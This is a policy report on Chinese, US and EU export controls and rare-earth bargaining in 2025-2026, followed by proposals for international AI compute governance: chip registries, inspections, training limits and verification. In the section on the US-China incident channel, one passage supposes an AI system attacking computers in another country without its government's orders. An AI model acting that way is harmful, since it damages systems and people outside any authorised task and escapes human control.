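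Governments have supported common entries for blocked items, but have kept other forms of coordination optional. In April 2025 they approved guidelines for sharing draft national lists. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025), which contains the guidelines, uses the phrase "on a voluntary basis" eight times in 15 paragraphs. The governments also agreed to keep policy discussions in their own working party, which held a high-level meeting that month. Most welcomed talks on using the catch-all more consistently, but some worried that broadening it would mean reopening the regulation.

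The Commission began a full evaluation of the EU's dual-use regulation in June 2026, and a public consultation was due to close on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission has until September 2028 to complete the evaluation. Transferring licensing power to Brussels would require new legislation.

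## China's export controls and their use in bargaining

For decades China was mainly a target of other countries' export controls, from CoCom's embargo to the American chip rules. Since 2020 it has built its own control system, modelled heavily on the American one, and in 2025 that system helped it get a major US rule suspended. Its strongest leverage came from rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

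### How China licenses dual-use exports

The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, is the basic statute. Its catch-all control is broader than the American and European ones. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows, or should know, that an unlisted item may endanger China's "national security or interest". The law also lets the government take countermeasures against any country that harms China by "abusing" export controls.

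The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) added procedures for export controls and replaced separate rules for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods. China published its first unified list of dual-use items on 15 November 2024, two weeks before the regulation took effect. The government can put temporary controls on unlisted items for two years at a time and extend them twice.

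The Commerce Ministry decides on licences, alone or with other agencies. *Export controls and economic sanctions policy in China* (Wang, Shi and Yuan, 2025) lists several that share the work, including customs, the industry ministry, the atomic energy authority and the military's equipment department. The regulation has no equivalent of the American votes and appeals between departments. A national coordinating body handles major matters, and the most sensitive exports need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, and sometimes also from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A company that is refused a licence can ask for reconsideration, but the second decision is final.

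The ministry has 45 working days (about nine weeks) to decide on a licence application, compared with 90 calendar days in the United States. The limit does not apply to cases that go to the State Council, and officials do not count time spent consulting experts or inspecting the buyer. An ordinary licence covers one sale to one buyer. Exporters with a good compliance system and regular customers can get a general licence, which covers repeated sales for up to three years. The fine for an unlicensed sale worth 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) or more is five to ten times the sale's value. In the United States, BIS fined Applied Materials the maximum, which was twice the value of the sales.

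Chinese companies must also get the ministry's consent before they accept an inspection by a foreign government. If the ministry withholds consent, BIS can put a Chinese buyer of American goods on its Unverified List and later on the Entity List, even though the buyer has only obeyed Chinese law.

China has three lists of foreign companies, each with an American counterpart:

| Chinese list | Who can be on it | Consequence | Nearest American list |
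|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Buyers that break end-use rules or may endanger China's security | The ministry can ban or restrict sales of dual-use items to them | Entity List |
| Watch list | Buyers that do not cooperate with Chinese checks | Exporters must submit a risk report, and the 45-day limit does not apply | Unverified List |
| Unreliable Entity List | Companies accused of harming China's interests | China can ban all trade with them and new investment by them | Entity List, but with wider penalties |

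China first used the Unreliable Entity List in 2023, against two American arms makers. SIPRI counts four additions in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025. Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, counts three in 2024 and 76 in 2025. On either count, China went from hardly using the list to using it regularly for retaliation within a year.

### The technology catalogue and AI models

A separate catalogue covers know-how. It bans the export of some technologies and restricts others, which need a licence from the Commerce Ministry. Companies exporting technologies that aren't in the catalogue only have to register their contracts, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023).

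The catalogue has included AI techniques since August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that China added technology for personalised recommendations, which TikTok depends on, and for recognising speech and text. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

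In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and it also covers some methods of designing AI chips. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, gives the ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply to models:

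| What the Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it over the internet | No licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |

The ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export and that already published technology would be exempt. The draft still goes further than the former American control on model weights, which exempted published models. A Chinese developer would have to apply for a permit before releasing a restricted model. Approval would be almost immediate, but the government would learn of the release in advance and could later make the permit harder to get. The draft was open for comment until 15 November 2026, and an interim rule already requires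 companies to register exports of the technologies it covers.

### April 2025: licences for seven rare earths

China began requiring export licences for a series of raw materials in 2023, starting with gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, it added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium let a magnet keep its strength when hot, so manufacturers need them for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

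The rule applied to every destination, and exports almost stopped while the ministry worked through the first applications. Chinese customs figures show that exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. European car-parts makers said in June that China had approved only about a quarter of their several hundred applications.

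CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that China stopped all rare-earth exports in mid-May. The magnet export figures do not show a complete halt, but they include many magnets that need no licence, so exports of the controlled kinds must have fallen by more than 74 per cent. Total magnet exports recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes by August.

China's export controls also hurt Chinese producers. Falling foreign orders left more material in China and lowered prices there, according to the consultancy Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* (2025).

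### October 2025: foreign goods with 0.1 per cent Chinese material

On 9 October 2025 China issued six notices. They covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), industrial diamonds, and some battery materials and processing technology. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for trade between other countries.

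Suppose a Japanese company makes a $2,000 motor with a magnet that contains $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium makes up 0.15 per cent of the motor's value, above the notice's limit of 0.1 per cent, so the company would need a Chinese licence to ship the motor to Texas. It would have to apply in Chinese and give the buyer a statement that the motor was subject to Chinese export controls. If the buyer planned to put the motor in a missile, the ministry would normally refuse the licence.

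The notice also affected AI hardware. Chipmakers coat wafers with metal from blocks called sputtering targets, some of which contain the listed rare earths. The ministry would decide case by case whether to approve material for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include nearly all advanced AI chips, and material for AI research with possible military uses. It could therefore have examined supplies to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, much as the United States examines supplies to Chinese factories.

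Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes the notice as China's first use of its own de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The two countries' rules compare as follows:

| | United States | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Covered if controlled content exceeds 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations; no minimum for some items | Covered from 0.1 per cent of the value |
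| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Many products, including advanced chips | Listed rare-earth items made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology |
| Domestic goods sent on from one foreign country to another | Licence depends on the item and destination | Licence for every destination outside China |
| Companies owned by listed companies | Covered at 50 per cent under the suspended Affiliates Rule | Normally refused if a listed parent owns 50 per cent |
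| Military buyers | Extra restrictions for certain countries | Normally refused for all countries |

China's threshold was 250 times lower than the usual American one, but it applied to far fewer products. More importantly, the United States exempts countries that adopt matching controls, while China exempted no countries and so antagonised Europe and Japan as well as the United States.

Enforcement would also have been harder for China. To trace a few dollars' worth of dysprosium through several factories, China would have had to rely on each supplier to pass on an honest statement. Its strongest sanction against a foreign company would have been to stop supplying it, since few foreign courts would enforce a Chinese fine.

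### The Affiliates Rule

China's notices came nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. Until then, BIS had applied the Entity List only to the organisations and addresses it named, so a listed company could order American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Their stakes were added together, so two listed companies with 25 per cent each would be enough. Miller & Chevalier point out that the US Treasury had long used a similar test for financial sanctions. BIS adopted the rule to reduce diversion.

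The rule closed a loophole, but it also covered large businesses that BIS had not chosen to list. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, belonged to the Chinese group Wingtech, which BIS had listed in December 2024. On the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management, citing fears that the company would move its technology and production to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) conclude that poor diplomatic preparation probably made the dispute worse.

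### The truce and its extension

The Affiliates Rule and the October notices were the second round of escalation in 2025. The table combines CSIS's account of that year with official announcements from 2026.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths; puts 27 American organisations on two lists |
| May 2025 | Warns companies about using Huawei's AI chips; restricts chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics | Sharply reduces rare-earth exports |
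| June 2025 | Agrees to lift those restrictions and license Nvidia's H20 | Agrees to issue rare-earth licences |
| 30 September 2025 | Publishes the Affiliates Rule | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Issues the six notices |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the six notices for a year |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension to the same day |

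China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November 2025. The notice's rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so the 0.1 per cent threshold never applied.

The two governments extended both suspensions by two months shortly before they were due to expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says that China was negotiating a lasting trade deal with the United States. Neither government has repealed its measure, so both will apply from 11 January 2027 unless the governments act again.

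The truce leaves several controls in place. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China listed in April 2025. China has extended its suspension of measures against 16 American organisations on its control list, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) states that exporters must still apply for a licence to sell them dual-use items. China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, but its ban on sales to the American military continues, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

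### What each side says about the other

China's government presents its rare-earth controls as normal non-proliferation policy. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson, quoted in SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), said that rare earths have both military and civilian uses and that controlling them is common international practice. Officials have also argued that foreign armies could use Chinese minerals in ways that threaten China. Rare earths do have military uses, and the United States gives much the same reason for restricting chips.

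The non-proliferation argument is weaker for the rest of the package. SIPRI finds that China's controls go well beyond the technical limits in the multilateral regimes and cover materials that few governments consider dual-use. The controls came two days after a tariff announcement and nine days after an American rule, which fits retaliation better than a response to a new military danger. Qiao-Franco and colleagues, some of them from Beijing universities, conclude that the system's main purpose is to deter and coerce in economic conflicts, with some benefits for Chinese industry.

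China in turn accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's development. It can point to the Entity List. By the count of CSIS, a Washington think tank, BIS added an average of ten Chinese companies a year to the list from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024. Many of the later additions were for supplying Russia, a conventional reason for export controls. The American restriction on ethane is much harder to defend, and CSIS thinks both governments were using such measures simply as bargaining chips.

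Foreign companies complain more about how China runs its system. In a 2025 survey, European importers said that approvals were slow and the process unclear, and some objected to requests for photographs of their production lines. China began issuing general licences for rare earths at the end of 2025, and some European companies have received them. After the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, American officials said that China was keeping its promises on licences, but Mariani reports that American buyers still complained of deliberate delays. Both accounts could be true, because a ministry can approve every application but do so too late to keep factories supplied.

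China's export controls have hit Japan hardest. In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users. It has also put 40 Japanese organisations on its control and watch lists this year. CSIS reports that in the first two months, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent. Falls this large suggest that civilian buyers also lost supplies.

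### What trading a control does to its credibility

CSIS argues that a government loses credibility when it gives up a security measure for economic concessions, because allies and adversaries then doubt the measure's purpose. The US suspension of the Affiliates Rule partly supports this argument. While the rule is suspended, listed companies can still buy through subsidiaries, a risk that the US government called serious in September 2025. But the US got rare earths in return, which it needs for missiles, and giving up a security measure can be sensible when it protects another security interest.

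Other governments cannot tell whether that was the reason. If the United States asks the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, Dutch ministers have to consider that the United States might drop its own half of the restriction in the next trade deal, leaving ASML with the losses. The MATCH Act would reduce this risk by putting such controls into statute.

China's October notices helped it win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule before their most far-reaching part had taken effect. Few people believe that the notices were only about non-proliferation, and every government that buys Chinese magnets now has good reason to think that China would use such controls again.

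Withdrawing a control also does not undo its effects. The United States and China each won a concession with their controls but lost some future leverage, because the other country increased support for its own suppliers. The United States restricted chip-design software for only a few weeks in 2025, but CSIS found that China moved funding to domestic suppliers and kept trying to replace American products after the restriction ended. China's controls had a similar effect in the United States, where the Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to invest in MP Materials, the owner of the country's only large rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years.

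### Does mutual dependence restrain both sides?

American export controls assume an adversary "that cannot retaliate in kind", according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school. China can retaliate, and some people hope this will make both governments more careful. The record partly supports that hope. Both rounds of escalation in 2025 ended within about two months, and CSIS wrote in 2026 that the United States had in effect paused all export control actions that might affect China.

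But mutual dependence did not prevent either round. It seems to have stopped the two governments only once factories were short of parts or about to be, which suggests that each had misjudged how the other would respond. The truce has also weakened. In November 2026, days after extending it, the United States issued its rule on remote access to AI chips, and it later added Megaspeed to the Entity List. China still extended its suspension on gallium and the other metals on 24 November. It may have decided that the American measures did not break the truce, or may be saving its response for the January deadline.

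This mutual dependence is also likely to be temporary. Both governments are spending heavily to end their own dependence, and the one that expects to take longer has a reason to use its leverage before the other side stops needing its exports. New mines, refineries and advanced chip factories all take years to build, and nobody knows which side will end its dependence first.

This balance gives little protection to countries with less leverage. Qiao-Franco and colleagues advise European governments to aim for "strategic indispensability", which means making things that others cannot do without and being ready to withhold them. The Netherlands already has such a product in ASML's lithography machines. The advice makes sense for each country, but if many followed it, companies would face more controls of the kind that stopped car factories in 2025.

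CSIS would rather have the United States and China negotiate limits on export controls in general. It suggests topics including how each government adds items and companies to its lists, how it checks foreign buyers, and how far its rules apply abroad. An agreement to discuss new controls before publishing them would be a modest start. Early discussion would give companies more time to stockpile, which is a serious drawback for chip controls but a smaller one for rules about company ownership.

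## Proposals for a new international body for AI

No international body reviews sales of AI chips or inspects the data centres that use them. Proposals for such a body range from a club of allied suppliers to a worldwide agreement that could halt the training of powerful models.

*Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2023) argues for a new multilateral export control regime. Kevin Wolf ran American dual-use export controls from 2010 to 2017, and Emily Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes selling advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing to build limits on training into the chips.

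| | Wolf and Weinstein | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Allied countries that make important technology | Chip-producing allies first, then importers that accept inspections | Ideally every country |
| Who decides | Each government, after consulting the others | An international agency certifies countries, and members withhold chips from the rest | Regulators, with an expert panel to revise the limit on training |
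| What they review | Items, buyers and uses | Countries' rules for AI developers, and the largest data centres | Chip production, chip sales and training runs |
| How they check | Shared intelligence and enforcement records | Chip registry, audits and inspections | Chip registry, customer checks, audits and limits built into chips |
| Why a state would accept | Easier trade with other members | Access to advanced chips | Fear of what a very powerful model could do |

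### A fifth regime of allied suppliers

Wolf and Weinstein would keep the four existing regimes and add a fifth. Its members could control items that Russia has kept off existing control lists and pursue aims outside the four regimes' mandates, such as keeping commercial technology from a particular country or from governments that use it for repression.

Wolf and Weinstein describe another problem besides Russia's veto. Outside the United States, most allied governments have little legal power to control anything the existing regimes have not listed. A government might agree that selling a chip to a particular company would be dangerous and still be unable to stop the sale. Wolf and Weinstein therefore want allies to adopt ten standards for their national systems before founding a new regime. Governments would give themselves the power to restrict unlisted items quickly, hire enough specialists,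 share declassified intelligence and promise not to use controls to protect their own industries.

Under the standards, officials should coordinate licensing only "to the extent possible", so one member could still approve a sale that another opposed. That makes the plan much weaker than CoCom, although an earlier version was called "COCOM's Daughter". A new regime would also need a rule for adding items to its control list. If additions required consensus, the Netherlands could block an entry on ASML's machines, whereas majority voting might force it to give up sales.

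Sceptics told Wolf and Weinstein that export control offices were already overstretched, that no country had a clear vision for a new regime, and that China would retaliate. Wolf and Weinstein accept the first point and say legislatures should pay for more staff. On retaliation, they argue that a coalition can reduce the harm, as partners did for Lithuania during its dispute with China over Taiwan. China's licensing of rare-earth exports has since weakened that argument, because allies can buy one another's unsold goods more easily than they can replace metals refined almost entirely by China.

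"Wassenaar minus one", which means coordinating export controls without Russia, would get around Russia's veto and might not require a new institution. American and European officials discussed the idea in January 2024. CSIS describes three ways to do it, and doubts that any would be simple. Members could try to expel Russia, but they have no procedure for this, and the attempt might drive out other members too. They could found a replacement, but many countries rely on the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worry that a new group would openly target China. Or they could continue to adopt matching controls and exempt one another from licensing, which experts consulted by CSIS consider the most promising.

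That last option is already working for quantum computers. Governments could add a short agreement to report refused licences to one another. This would give them one of a regime's most useful functions without a dispute over its mandate.

### Chips in return for inspections

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a bargain modeled on the rules for nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the IAEA's safeguards apply to it. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its standards.

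If Brazil wanted 50,000 such chips, it would first have to require its developers to give notice of their largest training runs, protect their model weights and submit to independent tests. The agency would check whether Brazil enforced these rules, at first by comparing published documents and later through remote monitoring and visits. Members could license the chips if Brazil complied, but would refuse its next order if it later turned inspectors away.

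Belfield thinks this threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years. But Brazil would keep the 50,000 chips it already had and could run existing models on them. The threat is therefore weaker against a country that is content to use models than against one that wants to train the most advanced ones.

Belfield would build the agreement in four stages:

1. Manufacturers give each chip an identity number, and a registry records its owners. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
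2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips include security features, such as location checks.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that have not joined the agency.

The first three stages would also help ordinary export enforcement, so governments could start them without committing to the fourth. These stages would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, where investigators had to reconstruct who held the servers.

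He expects the agency to begin without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it could not reassure the US and Chinese governments about each other.

American policy has since reduced the incentive to join Belfield's scheme. Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent its conditions. Approved users in the UAE can now get chips under a bilateral deal, without international inspections. Belfield argued that the scheme would be better for China than export controls, because China could regain access to chips by joining. That offer was more attractive before January 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case.

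### A worldwide limit on training

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include campaigners for a pause in AI development, want governments to be able to stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing. They call this a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would restrict exports and set quotas for chip production. A registry would track chips from the factory to the user, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers. The chips would stop working after a set number of operations or need a licence that regulators renewed periodically.

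This design depends more on China than the others do. A country with its own chip factories could stay outside and train any model it liked while members held back. Governments would probably join only if they feared a very powerful model more than they feared falling behind. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that this political will exists, but they want the mechanisms ready in case it appears.

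### What inspectors could verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. One method is to account for every hour that a data centre's chips are in use. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors confirm them, for instance by rerunning some in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

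Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 would need about 7 million hours to complete a run at the limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, which is barely enough. If inspectors confirm how 95 per cent of those chip-hours were used, the remaining 360,000 are far too few for the run. But the unconfirmed 5 per cent from 20 such data centres would together be enough.

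Splitting a training run between distant sites is difficult, but developers are getting better at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, but inspectors might still have to monitor fairly small sites as well as very large ones.

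Ansari's study rates 20 ways to monitor chips, verify their use or enforce limits:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres; electricity monitoring; cloud companies' records |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registries; location checks by software; customer checks |
| Needs research | Meters on chips; proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches |
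| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only when several governments approve |

The methods that a treaty needs most are among the least ready. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another four years. If work had started in April 2026, the controls would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. AI tools may shorten the design work, but owners would still have to replace their old chips.

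Scher and Thiergart suggested a faster route: attaching a secure processor to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. About a year and a half later, Ansari still put such processors in the research category. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than laboratory tests and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed, so unpublished prototypes could be further along.

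Controls built into a chip are harder to secure than to fit on it. One design for an off-switch spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But the owner has physical possession of the chip and could, for example, fake the chip's position by extracting the secret key it uses in location checks.

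A government laboratory could probably break into a single chip but could not easily break into thousands. Ansari therefore argues that chips need to show evidence of tampering rather than resist every attack. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is the more serious danger, since it would affect every chip in the batch.

Physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. They could also check that the cables between groups of chips are too slow for training but fast enough for answering users' questions. A treaty could therefore start before the technology is ready, if governments let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

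### Sovereignty, exclusion and the nuclear comparison

Governments have good reason to refuse chips that a foreign power could switch off. The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely, and it works in countries that have consented to its inspections. Some designers would require a majority of governments, or all of them, to approve certain actions. Nobody has worked out in detail how this would work, such as what would happen if one government did not reply. Inspections do not require an off-switch, but they can expose trade secrets. For that reason, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

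Poorer countries have a different complaint, that such an agreement would divide countries unfairly. CSIS writes that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Under Belfield's agreement, many countries with weak oversight would have to build a regulator before they could buy chips in large numbers. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this unfair, as they have with the nuclear treaty. He answers that the agency would also promote access to AI, for instance by helping members with skills and computing infrastructure, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy.

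That help would have to be substantial to compete with other offers. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. China has few advanced chips to spare, but it can offer models and training without asking for inspections.

Critics also say that inspectors cannot track AI like uranium, because AI is software. Belfield replies that training depends on large, visible data centres and on a supply chain even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The controls could also be narrow, since only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip.

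He is right about production, but the comparison is weaker when applied to use. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect, while a calculation leaves none once it finishes, unless the chip or its operator keeps a record.

### When a capability needs less computing

All limits based on computing weaken as developers find more efficient methods. If training a model with a dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips for a month, and better methods cut the computing needed to a sixth each year, then after two years fewer than 300 chips could do it in the same time. Developers can also train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.

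Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. This keeps the limit up to date, but each reduction extends the rules to more universities and ordinary businesses. The panel also learns of a more efficient method only after someone has used it. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or distributed training made large clusters unnecessary.

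This is the most serious objection to the two more ambitious plans, because it gets stronger while engineers develop the hardware. It is less serious for a suppliers' regime, whose members can revise their lists and do not promise to detect every powerful model.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to hold talks, and in 2024 ten countries and the EU decided to form a network of AI safety institutes, which test models. Belfield hoped that the network would develop the first common standards for an international agency, but the network has no power over chip sales.

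During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next meeting is due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the White House's account of both the dialogue and the channel. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the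 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and the first country's government wanted to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

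The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such a promise is hard to check because inspections that count chips don't show whether a human approved a strike.

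Arms control offers a model for a modest first step. The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, so the US-Soviet arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means that didn't need the other side's cooperation. The United States and China could similarly monitor each other's largest data centres using satellite images and estimates of electricity use. These would show roughly how much computing a site could do, but not whether it was training an AI model or doing other work, such as weather forecasting.
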